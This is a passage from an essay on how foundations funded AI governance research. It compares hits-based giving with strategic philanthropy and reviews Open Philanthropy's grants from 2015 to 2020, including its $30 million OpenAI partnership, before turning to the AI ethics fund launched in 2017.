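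The review gave Open Philanthropy limited credit. The competition would have gone ahead without its money, and only about eight of the 37 projects were below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Some of those might have been funded anyway if the panel had trimmed other budgets. Six of the eight appeared to be going fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected. Amodei's advice may also have mattered. Ten proposals probably reached the second round because of Amodei's support, and four of them won grants. Lempel thought Open Philanthropy's participation had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth the time.

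The staff had also become more worried about proposals that addressed AI safety in name only and sought money for work the researchers would have done anyway. Another lesson was that funding multi-year projects through a series of one-year grants, as the institute had done, made it harder for recipients to plan and hire. Many projects had budgets of around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected one graduate student to cost.

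There were some signs of influence on public funders. A National Science Foundation official contacted Stuart Russell, partly because of the open letter, and Russell pressed the foundation to use similar language in one of its calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy could not tell whether the grant competition had contributed.

Open Philanthropy judged 13 projects either particularly likely to help the field grow or promising enough that it might have funded them itself. It was less enthusiastic about six projects on policy and strategy, which it probably would not have funded directly and some of which it thought might have happened anyway. It had not evaluated them in depth and had little confidence in this judgement. Its review did not name the six, but if the Oxford-Cambridge centre was among them, the judgement looks mistaken in hindsight. Sandberg records that Open Philanthropy later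 became the Future of Humanity Institute's most important funder and that Dafoe's programme grew into the institute's largest team.

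## Two ways to fund an unproven field: hits-based giving and strategic philanthropy

Since the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition, donors to AI governance research have struggled to tell which projects will matter. They have few past successes to copy, and most of the harm they hope to prevent has not happened.

Open Philanthropy adopted hits-based giving, in which a funder accepts that most of its grants may fail, since a few very large successes can justify the whole portfolio. In strategic philanthropy, a funder sets a specific goal, plans how its grants will lead to that goal, and measures progress against the plan. The Hewlett Foundation did much to develop this approach and later funded work on cybersecurity and AI.

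### Betting on a few large successes

*Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky 2016) explained how Open Philanthropy meant to choose its grants, which Holden Karnofsky and Cari Tuna had to approve. Open Philanthropy aimed to maximise expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths is as good as one with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing. Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to fund work that was more than 90 percent likely to fail.

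That example gives no reason to prefer the risky grant. Karnofsky expected the best giving to be risky, partly because of history. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on farming in poor countries, which helped start the Green Revolution and, by a common estimate, saved more than a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. One such success could make up for many failures. Foundations are also freer than governments or companies to take risks, because they don't need votes or profits. And if an idea has strong evidence and expert agreement behind it, someone else has probably already funded it.

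Karnofsky concluded that several sensible rules would screen out the best grants. Open Philanthropy would not insist on strong evidence, go to great lengths to avoid controversy or defer to experts, though he would take it as a bad sign if no expert agreed. Staff would also not have to justify every grant fully in writing, because he feared they would shy away from good grants whose case was hard to summarise. So staff wrote an internal case first, and other people turned it into a public page once the decision-makers had approved the basic idea.

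Trust in particular people replaces these rules. In Karnofsky's ideal case, a staff member who knows a subject deeply is excited about someone whose unusual approach few others appreciate. The idea sounds strange to the person who has to approve it, but the staff member has already thought about how it might fail. Open Philanthropy then funds the work with few or no conditions. Karnofsky also wanted as few people as possible to make each decision, because a compromise among many tends to be defensible but seldom extraordinary. A researcher funded this way has a lot of freedom, but getting the grant depends heavily on the opinion of one or two people.

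He still expected staff to ask how important, neglected and tractable a problem was, find out what other funders were doing, and consider both the best and worst plausible results of a grant.

### Planning backwards from a goal

In *Strategic Philanthropy and its Discontents*, an essay for a Stanford symposium in March 2015, Brest lists three requirements for strategic philanthropy: donors state clear goals, they or their recipients pursue strategies backed by evidence, and both sides monitor progress so they can correct course. The theory does not tell donors which goals to choose. Brest compares a strategy to a flight plan, which a pilot can draw up only after someone has picked the destination.

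The Hewlett Foundation's *Outcome Focused Grantmaking* (2012) breaks the process into ten elements and follows one programme, Deeper Learning, through them. The programme aimed to teach American students skills such as critical thinking. After setting this goal, staff wrote a theory of change, an account of why the planned activities should achieve it. They thought schools would change if state and federal policy supported them, good teaching practices spread, a network of model schools showed the benefits, and universities helped set standards.

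They then chose indicators and set targets of engaging 15 percent of American students in deeper learning by 2017 and 80 percent by 2025. Working backwards, staff calculated that they would need five to ten states to change their policies and 100 strong school systems and community colleges to serve as examples. They estimated the return on each possible activity and dropped those with low estimates, including data systems for community colleges. The plan included annual progress reports, formal evaluations every other year and an outside review at the end. Staff assumed that the strategy would last eight years and set out what might lead them to change or end it sooner.

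Strategic philanthropy can include long shots, which Brest defended as firmly as Karnofsky did. At a conference in 2014, he said he had thought campaigns for American and global limits on greenhouse gases, which Hewlett helped to fund, were very unlikely to succeed. James Wilsdon, a professor at the University of Sussex, put the odds at 5 to 10 percent at best and found it "pretty shocking" to spend half a billion dollars on them. Brest answered that a large enough benefit justifies a large risk of failure.

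Strategic philanthropists and hits-based funders mainly disagree about how much a funder should work out before paying, and who should do it. A strategic philanthropist writes down the path to the goal and checks whether events follow it. A hits-based funder spends more effort on choosing the person and lets them work out much of the path. But this difference depends on how narrow the goal is. Brest pointed out that a donor who wants to protect the environment can give general support to many groups, while a donor who wants to protect one species of grouse will find few such groups and may have to pay for specific projects. Likewise, a donor who cared about AI risk in general would find more groups to support this way than one who wanted a particular safety standard.

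### How a chance of harm changes the sums

In Hewlett's guide, a grant's expected return is the potential benefit times the likelihood of success times the share of the result due to the grant, divided by the cost. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, Muehlhauser uses similar arithmetic for a hits-based funder. He imagines a $1 million grant with a 60 percent chance of having almost no effect and a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. The expected benefit is 40 units (0.4 × 100), at $25,000 per unit.

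Muehlhauser added a term to Hewlett's formula for the chance that a grant does harm. If the grant also has a 20 percent chance of causing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls from 40 units to 20, and each unit costs $50,000. The table extends his example with illustrative rows for a 10, 30 or 40 percent chance of harm.

| Chance of 100 units of benefit | Chance of 100 units of harm | Expected benefit | Cost per unit |
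|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| 40% | 10% | 30 units | $33,333 |
| 40% | 20% | 20 units | $50,000 |
| 40% | 30% | 10 units | $100,000 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 units | No expected benefit |

The cost of achieving a given expected benefit rises faster and faster as a grant's chance of doing harm approaches its chance of helping. A grant that is twice as likely to help as to harm is only half as good as one that has the same chance of helping and cannot do harm. Cutting a harmless grant's chance of success from 40 to 20 percent would cause the same loss. A hits-based funder can therefore tolerate many grants that achieve nothing, but not many that backfire.

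Muehlhauser calls this problem sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether achieving a goal would do good or harm. He encountered it more often in AI governance than in some of Open Philanthropy's other work, such as its grants for technical research on AI alignment. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might increase economic growth and so make politics less of a fight over fixed resources, or it might leave too little time to prepare. Both are intermediate goals, which a funder pursues because they should improve a later outcome. Open Philanthropy often chose not to prioritize such goals because it was uncertain about their sign.

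It can also make research a better buy than advocacy. Suppose a $1 million campaign for a regulation would succeed, but the regulation is equally likely to do 100 units of good or 100 units of harm. The campaign has an expected value of zero. If a $200,000 study could determine which it would be, the funder would run the campaign only when the answer was favourable, or half the time. On average it would spend $700,000, including the study, and gain 50 units, at $14,000 a unit. The value of the research depends on how reliably it improves the funder's decision. If the study were right only 70 percent of the time, the gain would fall to 20 units and the cost would rise to $35,000 a unit.

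In a portfolio of grants, one success can make up for many failures. For example, a funder might make ten grants of $1 million, each with a 10 percent chance of producing 400 units and otherwise no effect. Each is worth 40 units in expectation, like Muehlhauser's first grant. If one succeeds and nine fail, the funder gets 400 units for $10 million, which is again $25,000 a unit. If one of the nine instead does 200 units of harm, the cost per unit doubles to $50,000.

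No one can measure such units in AI governance, and people can come to trust invented numbers more than they should. Brest quotes a staff member of the Robin Hood Foundation, an anti-poverty charity in New York, who found that once somebody had given a programme a benefit-cost ratio of seven to one, people held on to that number however many papers explained its weaknesses. A reply to Brest in the Stanford Social Innovation Review objected that this way of thinking reduces philanthropy to something like a business deal. Brest had called it a mindset rather than a requirement to calculate. The mindset is enough for dealing with sign uncertainty, because a funder can see without exact figures that a serious chance of harm should count heavily against a grant.

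### The Nunn-Lugar precedent

Muehlhauser gives the Nunn-Lugar Act, the 1991 law on dismantling Soviet warheads, as his example of a great success in technology governance. As the Soviet Union broke up, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, and more than a million people worked at its nuclear facilities.

Private funders were supporting the experts before the crisis came to a head. According to the Commonwealth Club, a Californian public-affairs forum, a team of Harvard and Stanford scholars conceived the approach in 1990 and 1991 and got most of their funding from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. Ash Carter of Harvard and William Perry of Stanford, both later secretaries of defense, led the work. Carnegie Corporation of New York (2012) says it first requested a committee on reducing nuclear danger, led by the former presidential adviser McGeorge Bundy, and then funded the Prevention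 of Proliferation Task Force through grants to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Open Philanthropy (2014), notes of a conversation with the nuclear-security grantmaker Carl Robichaud, also lists the MacArthur and Ford foundations among the funders of the early research and pilot projects.

Senator Sam Nunn at first failed to win support for legislation. *Case study traits of contributors to a significant policy* reports that some senators told him they would not vote for a bill they could not explain in a one-minute sound bite. Nunn then joined forces with Richard Lugar, a Republican. Both already took part in the Carnegie group, which met regularly to discuss proliferation.

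After the failed coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, members of the group contributed to a report on the control of the Soviet arsenal. Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, arranged for Carter to present the findings to Nunn and Lugar in November, shortly before publication. After the meeting, Carter and three Senate aides stayed to draft the legislation. Nunn later said that the report had an "astounding effect" and that the senators built a consensus within three to four weeks.

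For the first two years, Congress let the Department of Defense move $400 million a year into the programme from its existing projects. Muehlhauser reports that by 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles. Other parts did less well, and few of the Soviet weapons experts it tried to move into civilian work found permanent jobs there.

Some of this fits hits-based giving. The foundations backed a few capable people, and modest research funding helped release a very large sum of public money. Nobody could have planned for the coup. But these people were insiders, not outsiders with an idea that few appreciated. Bundy had advised President Kennedy, and another member of that first committee, Admiral William Crowe, had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

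Strategic philanthropists can also claim this case as an example of their approach, because Carnegie had a clear goal, chose people who could reach it and brought legislators into the discussion early. The path from research to briefing to law is the kind that a theory of change describes. But the accounts contain no targets, calculation of expected return or exit date. MacArthur announced its departure from the field only after about 40 years, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*.

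The precedent therefore supports paying good people to work on a clear problem before officials want the answer. That idea is part of both theories, so the precedent gives little reason to choose one over the other. The Green Revolution doesn't settle the choice either. Karnofsky calls it a hit, while another reply to Brest in the Stanford Social Innovation Review lists it among the great examples of strategic philanthropy.

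It is also hard to say how much difference the foundations made. The senators and their aides were already working on a similar scheme when Carter briefed them, so some law might have passed without the report. If the report raised the chances by even a few percentage points, funding it was probably still an excellent decision. Muehlhauser used the story only to show that governance can greatly reduce a risk from technology, and he did not suggest that AI resembles loose nuclear weapons. An important difference for funders is that almost everyone involved in 1991 agreed that fewer unguarded warheads would be good, while AI governance funders had no comparable goal that was so clearly good.

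### Working without an agreed measure

According to Hewlett's guide, a funder needs indicators to know whether a strategy is working. For Deeper Learning, Hewlett could count students, whereas a funder of AI governance research can count papers, trained researchers or laws, but none of these is its goal. Sign uncertainty makes the problem worse, because a programme might meet its target for new laws and still leave the world less safe. In 2020 Muehlhauser had no concrete list of intermediate goals to offer because Open Philanthropy's views on their likely effects were still changing.

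Brest thought some fields could not start with firm targets. In an earlier article, *The Power of Theories of Change*, he argued that funders of a young field must rely on informed intuition and should together support several competing ideas, with evidence coming later. His example is KIPP, a group of American charter schools that began with two teachers in the mid-1990s and received a large gift in 2000 based on little more than anecdotes. An evaluation in 2005 compared its pupils with similar ones elsewhere, and by 2008 KIPP was ready for a randomised trial.

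That sequence is reasonable for schools, where each year brings similar pupils and another chance to test the method, but governance researchers cannot repeat the arrival of transformative AI. Brest saw a similar difficulty in campaigns to change policy, where conditions shift quickly and a tactic that worked once may later fail. He quotes *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, which advises funders to judge the advocates, especially their ability to read events and adapt, rather than each campaign. This brings strategic philanthropy quite close to Karnofsky's reliance on people.

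Brest accepted an even looser approach for problems that nobody can yet define. Hewlett tried to build a field of people who could develop solutions to cybersecurity problems, rather than promote particular solutions. An AI governance funder could likewise make growing the field its first goal. But Brest warned that funders tend to trust their intuitions for too long, particularly when they have already spent a lot on them. A larger field is a reasonable early target, but the funder eventually has to ask whether the people in it have found out anything useful.

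Hits-based giving lets a funder start without a way to measure success, but someone must eventually recognise the hit. That is easy with a vaccine and much harder when success means that a catastrophe did not occur. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, restated the theory in *Hits-Based Giving*, which is stricter about this than the 2016 essay. Coefficient Giving still does not require strong evidence in advance, but it says that staff will not fund a project if they are unsure what success would look like. In AI governance, staff can often describe a successful project, such as a sound analysis that officials read, but they may not know whether it would make a good outcome from transformative AI more likely.

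### Luck and friendship

A funder who expects nine out of ten grants to fail can explain away almost any record. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get*, sympathised with GiveWell's more cautious approach and offered $1,500 for a study of how often hits-based grants succeed. Ten grants would reveal very little about a funder's success rate. If, for illustration, each grant has an independent 10 percent chance of success, there is a 35 percent chance that all ten fail, while a worse funder with a 5 percent success rate still has a 40 percent chance of at least one success. Grants in one field are also not fully independent. If Open Philanthropy was wrong about transformative AI, many of its AI grants would disappoint together.

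Karnofsky acknowledged that his historical examples might suffer from survivorship bias, the error of studying only the winners. He replied that Rockefeller, McCormick and the others would already have been on a short list of the most prominent donors to their causes, so he had not searched through thousands of forgotten philanthropists to find them. This reduces the concern a little, but it does not show how many of their other gambles failed.

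Coefficient Giving's later answer is better. Its staff forecast the odds that a grant will succeed and track how the forecasts turn out, which could show over many grants whether they have any skill. They also suspect that their estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and treat this as a practical reason to favour safer options. The organisation names both successes and disappointments, though none are from AI governance. Its early funding for David Baker's laboratory helped produce AI tools for designing proteins, and Baker won a Nobel Prize in 2024, but most of the pandemic-preparedness funding its grantees argued for never arrived.

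Relying on trusted people also risks favouritism, as Karnofsky openly acknowledged. He lived with friends who shared his interest in effective giving, and he refused to bar friends from advising him or seeking grants, because a few projects might account for most of the good Open Philanthropy did and he did not want to miss one. Instead, staff would tell decision-makers about any relevant ties, look for the best opposing arguments and consult colleagues without such ties.

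These safeguards depend on the good faith of the people inside the organisation. Outsiders could once check some of the personal ties, such as the friendship disclosed in the 2015 grant to the Future of Life Institute. In August 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it funded. Privacy may have been a good reason for the change, but it became harder for a rejected applicant to tell whether another group's grant reflected an unusual judgement or a favour.

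### Plans that harden too soon

Strategic philanthropists face nearly the opposite complaint, that they commit themselves to early guesses. The best-known version came from three supporters of the approach, John Kania, Mark Kramer and Patty Russell, who admitted in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2014 that its results had often disappointed them. (Mark Kramer, a consultant, is not the Larry Kramer who led Hewlett.) They distinguished simple, complicated and complex problems. Building a hospital is simple because people know how to do it. Developing a vaccine is complicated, but each attempt adds to what researchers know, and a formula that works once will work again. Improving the health of a whole population is complex because many causes affect one another and a success in one place may not repeat elsewhere. They thought conventional plans suited simple and complicated problems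 but misled funders about complex ones.

For complex problems they recommended "emergent strategy", in which a funder keeps a clear goal but works out the route with others and changes it as events unfold. John Cawley of the McConnell Foundation in Canada told them it was like having a compass instead of a map. Their main example was a $42 million Rockefeller programme to encourage investment with social aims, which began without a formal theory of change. In its first two years, 70 percent of the money went to expanding the leading investment intermediaries. Later the staff saw that governments had become more open to the idea, and moved most of the funding to research, joint projects and advocacy.

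AI governance looks complex by this definition. Companies, governments and researchers all react to one another, and the technology keeps changing. A funder committing to a ten-year plan in 2015 would have had to guess which AI methods would matter and which governments would care.

Frumkin, a scholar of philanthropy, replied that the three had attacked a straw man, a funder who follows a causal model without ever reconsidering it. Hewlett's guide partly supports this defence, since it tells staff to revise their plans as they learn, and the Deeper Learning budget included a reserve for unexpected opportunities. But Brest conceded that many foundations shelve their plans or use them to justify what they were already doing. Letts, who welcomed the article, found it odd that foundations constrain themselves so much when they have so much independence.

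Emergent strategy also has a weakness. A funder that can change both its plan and its measures of success along the way can nearly always find something that went well. Rockefeller could at least point to the about $6 billion of new capital that went into such investments over four years. Kania and his colleagues reported that three-quarters of the growth could be tied directly to the foundation's work. A funder of AI governance research that took the same approach would have no such total to check itself against.

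## Open Philanthropy's governance grants, 2015 to 2020

Open Philanthropy began applying hits-based giving to AI governance before it knew of any policy it wanted to promote. It started with *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, one of the "shallow investigations" its staff conduct to decide what to research further. By December 2020, it had made 37 grants at least partly for their effect on AI governance, 17 of them in 2020.

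### The case for AI in 2016

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, announced that AI risk would be a major priority that year and defined transformative AI. In a follow-up essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which shares its main title with the earlier study, he put the chance of such AI by 2036 at 10 percent or more. He held that estimate with what he called moderate robustness and was much surer that the chance was at least 1 percent.

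Karnofsky considered a twenty-year horizon urgent because philanthropy had often taken decades to produce results, especially when its main contribution was to help organisations and fields grow. He also thought the stakes were so high that even a 10 percent chance made AI more important than any of the American policy issues Open Philanthropy had explored. He was most concerned about deliberate misuse of powerful AI and about accidents in which a system pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

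Karnofsky also thought other donors were neglecting the problem. Musk was the only private funder of comparable size that Open Philanthropy knew of, and he had turned his attention to OpenAI, then a new nonprofit laboratory. Karnofsky wanted institutions with policy expertise to work through different scenarios for transformative AI, asking how governments, companies and individual researchers should respond in each and what early signs would show that one was becoming more likely. These institutions could start with near-term questions about surveillance and drones.

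The main doubt was whether anyone could do useful work so early. Transformative AI might be more than a century away, and Karnofsky had no law or standard to recommend. He suspected that regulation at the time would do more harm than good, by slowing useful systems that posed few risks or by driving research underground or abroad. People paid to think about misuse would have a reason to draw attention to it, which might bring on such regulation. But press coverage had already made early regulation a possibility, so he was interested in funding analysts who could judge when governments should step in, even if they advised against it for the foreseeable future.

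Open Philanthropy had few grants ready to make, so it mainly committed its senior staff's time. They asked 35 AI researchers for conversations, deliberately seeking out sceptics, and 25 of these had taken place when Karnofsky wrote. He became slightly more confident because he met fewer strong sceptics than he expected. This is modest reassurance, since a few prominent researchers he thought might be highly sceptical had declined to talk. Karnofsky listed the danger of an echo chamber among his reservations.

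### Small university grants and a large one

The first governance grants were small. Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts general support 2016* records a $32,000 grant to AI Impacts, which studies strategic questions about advanced AI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended two gifts to Yale, totaling $299,320, for Dafoe's research on the global politics of AI. They paid for two full-time research assistants, travel, and Dafoe's relocation and health insurance while he worked in Oxford. In 2018 a further £323,646 went to Oxford.

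The law school at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) received five times as much as Yale. According to Longterm Wiki's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*, a copy of the grant page, Edward Parson and Richard Re planned to use the $1,536,222 to hire two fellows for three years, publish papers and hold workshops. Both grants funded academics who already had posts, but the Yale grant helped start the group that became GovAI.

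In July 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended a much larger package for the Future of Humanity Institute. Good Ventures lists it as up to £13,328,434 over three years. The ceiling later rose to £13,428,434, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*. The sum committed was $12,250,810, roughly 70 percent of the ceiling at the exchange rate of Dafoe's Oxford grant. The rest depended on whether the institute could hire people.

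Only part of the package was governance funding, since it covered AI risk, biosecurity and "macrostrategy", the study of what most affects humanity's long-term prospects. The largest parts were for a training programme under Owen Cotton-Barratt and for hiring and keeping staff in biosecurity and in Dafoe's programme. Muehlhauser later guessed that less than 35 percent of the award supported governance, which would be at most $4.3 million of the committed money. That upper limit is still nearly six times what Open Philanthropy gave directly for Dafoe's research at Yale and Oxford.

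### The $30 million board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million in general support for OpenAI over three years. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership instead, in which Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy (2017) said that the case for the grant depended on this partnership rather than on the research it would fund.

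Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI because it thought that, if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy's staff doubted they could plan ten years ahead, so they wanted to be close enough to OpenAI to react to events. Karnofsky expected to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, good basic research and serious analysis of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy also hoped the partnership would make safety work more respectable and improve the career prospects of people who did it.

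When it launched, OpenAI emphasised distributing AI widely, whereas Open Philanthropy thought laboratories might need to keep some breakthroughs secure. The two organisations also had very close personal ties. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, but they meant that the people best placed to judge OpenAI for it were not neutral.

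Within weeks, Hoffman (2017) criticised the price in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. One possible explanation was that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend $30 million on AI and no other organisation could absorb that much. Hoffman replied that this contradicted Open Philanthropy's own statement that the main benefit would come from the partnership.

The seat gave Karnofsky formal influence, as he was one of four directors OpenAI listed after Musk left the board in early 2018. He gave it up in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to found Anthropic, a competitor. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board that year and was one of the directors who dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned within days and Toner left the board.

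A more serious criticism is that the money helped OpenAI speed up AI progress and so left the world less time to prepare. Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, doubts this and is practically certain that OpenAI would have started anyway. He thinks that without the grant, most likely either OpenAI would have raised its next round of money and set up its for-profit company before 2019, or its other early donors would have given more. He credits Karnofsky with making room on the board for safety and governance concerns, but says that such influence is hard to prove and that he is unsure what he can legally share. Karnofsky told the Dwarkesh Podcast that faster progress is bad, all else being equal, but that OpenAI had also done good things and set important precedents.

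Both men are defending a decision they helped to make. Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would become extraordinarily important, which was far from obvious in 2017. It had also planned to ask whether the partnership made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, but Moskovitz gives no specific example. His account suggests that without the grant, OpenAI would have turned to investors sooner. If that delay was the grant's main effect, much of its value depends on what Karnofsky and his fellow directors did with the extra time.

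### Four priorities by 2020

By the end of 2020, Open Philanthropy had a clearer idea of what it wanted to fund, and Muehlhauser described four priorities. One was research into which intermediate goals would help, how AI might develop, and which capabilities could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He gave the funding for GovAI as an example. This priority follows from uncertainty about whether pursuing a given intermediate goal would do good or harm.

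Open Philanthropy supported a few goals that it already judged to be good. The clearest was high assurance, which means strong grounds for confidence that an AI system will behave as intended, even in conditions that differ from its tests. Muehlhauser wanted better methods for achieving it and wider awareness of how difficult it is. In 2020 Open Philanthropy funded work on the subject by Andrew Lohn, partly through RAND, and by Michèle Flournoy and colleagues at WestExec, a Washington consultancy. The benefit of this work is easier to see than that of a particular law, because under almost any set of rules, companies and governments need to know whether their systems are reliable. A weak test could still give them false confidence.

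To build the field, Open Philanthropy funded individuals as well as institutions. Longterm Wiki's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers — Scholarship Support* says the 2020 scholarships gave people flexible support to pursue or explore careers in AI policy. A few applicants had not yet accepted their offers, in some cases because they might not get into graduate school. Open Philanthropy also paid for career advice from 80,000 Hours, a charity connected with effective altruism. Muehlhauser hoped to build the professional networks and ways of proving expertise that a young field lacks.

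The remaining priority was training and advice for governments and companies, particularly about competition between great powers. Muehlhauser's examples were the new Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and the Wilson Center, a Washington policy forum that ran seminars on AI for congressional and executive-branch staff and some members of Congress. For its summer 2020 series, the Wilson Center (2020) planned six off-the-record online sessions on Fridays between 12 June and 24 July. Technologists and scholars would introduce the basics of machine learning and then discuss its implications for security.

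Open Philanthropy hoped the seminars would raise the "salience" of AI policy in Washington and help it identify influential thinkers there, according to Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (February 2020)*. Four years earlier, Karnofsky had worried about drawing attention to the subject. A closed course for officials was a cautious approach because it reached the people who would write any regulation and did not add to the alarm in the press. Open Philanthropy had first supported the series in July 2018, and it made its third grant in June 2020, according to Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (June 2020)*.

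The table shows 12 of the 37 grants, with Muehlhauser's guess at how much of each supported governance.

| Year | Recipient | Sum | Purpose | Governance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1,186,000 | Research competition | Under 35% |
| 2016 | AI Impacts | $32,000 | Strategic questions about AI | 35–90% |
| 2017 | Yale | $299,320 | Dafoe's research on global politics | Over 90% |
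| 2017 | UCLA School of Law | $1,536,222 | Two fellows, research and meetings | Over 90% |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 | General support and a partnership | 35–90% |
| 2018 | Oxford | $429,770 | Dafoe's research on global politics | Over 90% |
| 2018 | Future of Humanity Institute | $12,250,810 committed | AI risk, biosecurity and macrostrategy | Under 35% |
| 2019 | Georgetown | $55,000,000 | Launch of CSET | Over 90% |
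| 2020 | Wilson Center (February) | $368,440 | Policy seminars | Over 90% |
| 2020 | GovAI | $450,000 | General support | Over 90% |
| 2020 | Wilson Center (June) | $496,540 | More policy seminars | Over 90% |
| 2020 | World Economic Forum | Up to $50,000 | Workshop on AI policy | Over 90% |

The Georgetown award, spread over five years according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, is about 15 times as large as the other seven awards marked "over 90%" combined. Most of the money therefore went to one security think tank, although the grants look much more varied when counted by number. Muehlhauser's full list includes several other security research centres and the economist Robin Hanson at George Mason University.

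Muehlhauser's percentages imply that governance accounted for $63 million to $90 million of these 12 awards. Most of that range comes from OpenAI, where the governance share could be between $10.5 million and $27 million. Muehlhauser warned that the percentages were only guesses and played no official role in budgets. He also explained that spending varied greatly from year to year with his colleagues' time and the opportunities they found, so the burst of grants in 2020 does not necessarily reflect a change of strategy.

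In the same account, Muehlhauser listed work that he suspected had improved the odds of a good outcome, whether or not Open Philanthropy had funded it. The list included studies of semiconductor supply chains, the Wilson Center seminars, and proposals for cooperation between AI developers. He presumed that each had helped only very slightly, and he was usually not quite certain that it had helped at all.

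### What Open Philanthropy left out

Some gaps in the funding were deliberate. In 2016 Karnofsky gave lower priority to job losses and inequality caused by automation. He expected these problems to develop gradually enough for society to respond, to do less extreme damage than misuse or accidents, and to attract more attention from others. He was interested in self-driving cars, surveillance and policing by robots, but he thought transformative AI accounted for most of the cause's importance. By this reasoning, software that made unfair loan decisions would rarely be a priority in itself.

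The boundary was not strict. According to Longterm Wiki's *World Economic Forum — Global AI Council Workshop*, the World Economic Forum grant paid for a workshop on policies for future prosperity, part of a series on productivity and human wellbeing. Open Philanthropy had also funded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, in 2016. But it chose such projects for what they might contribute to its long-term aim, so other foundations were a better source of funding for work such as campaigning for a law against biased hiring software.

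Open Philanthropy still took much the same view in 2025. Two of its leaders, Berger and Oehlsen, wrote in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that they often found proposed regulation of smaller harms too restrictive. They supported government action against catastrophic risks but were typically sceptical of rules that would not reduce those risks.

In their retrospective, Berger and Oehlsen defend the early grants as reasonable given that nobody knew which policies would help. Open Philanthropy funded academic research, new institutions and training, and gave recipients a lot of freedom. Many recipients disagreed about what the risks were and how to reduce them, which Berger and Oehlsen call "a feature of our approach, not a bug". As a later example, they cite two studies on biological weapons by groups that Open Philanthropy had funded. One found that language models could help people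 with little or no laboratory training develop new pathogens, while the other, by RAND, found that the models of the time did not substantially increase the risk of an attack. The two studies looked at somewhat different conditions.

This is good evidence that recipients could reach opposing conclusions. It is weaker evidence of breadth, because both groups were studying how AI might contribute to a catastrophe. Their account of the early years also leaves out the OpenAI grant, through which Open Philanthropy wanted a direct say in OpenAI's decisions.

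Berger and Oehlsen have a stronger case on the timing of AI. They recall that a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036 felt very bold in 2016, and think such views now look accurate or even conservative. In Open Philanthropy's review of 2024, Berger called the early judgement and the spending on field-building "very prescient". But being right about the technology does not show that a funder spent enough or chose the right grants. Berger admitted that Open Philanthropy had expanded its technical safety grants too slowly, partly because it was disappointed with earlier ones.

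Berger was also disappointed by the lack of progress on policy in 2024. Although Karnofsky had warned in 2016 that alarm about AI could turn researchers who opposed regulation against the whole subject, Berger had not foreseen how strongly opponents of safety regulation would organise. He wondered whether safety advocates had provoked some of the backlash by going too far.

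## Foundations that paid for AI ethics and accountability, 2017 to 2022

In 2016, the newsroom ProPublica reported racial bias in software that American courts used to assess defendants. That same year, a driver died in a car running on autopilot, and false stories spread on social media before the Brexit referendum and the American presidential election. Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022) cite these events as background to the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, which they evaluated for its donors. The public-interest foundations made such problems a priority, which Open Philanthropy rarely did.

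### Five donors and two universities

Omidyar Network (2017) announced the fund on 10 January 2017 with $27 million in commitments. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, promised $10 million, as did Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. The Knight Foundation, which grew out of a newspaper fortune, added $5 million. The Hewlett Foundation and Jim Pallotta, founder of the investment firm Raptor Group, committed $1 million each.

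The Miami Foundation held the money as fiscal sponsor. Two "anchor institutions", the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, were to do much of the work. They were also the fund's two biggest recipients, and they joined the three largest donors on the governing board that would distribute awards. In October 2017 the fund set up an 18-person steering committee, with six voting members, to advise on procedures and the choice of grantees.

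The donors were not hostile to the industry. Their list of possible questions included both what controls AI needed and how engineers and entrepreneurs could stay free to innovate and profit. Hoffman had helped create OpenAI in December 2015 (Johnson, 2017, *LinkedIn and eBay Founders Launch $27 Million Fund to Tackle AI Ethics*), and by July 2017 he also sat on Microsoft's board. He complained that AI could influence decisions on health care or criminal justice while its data and code remained largely invisible.

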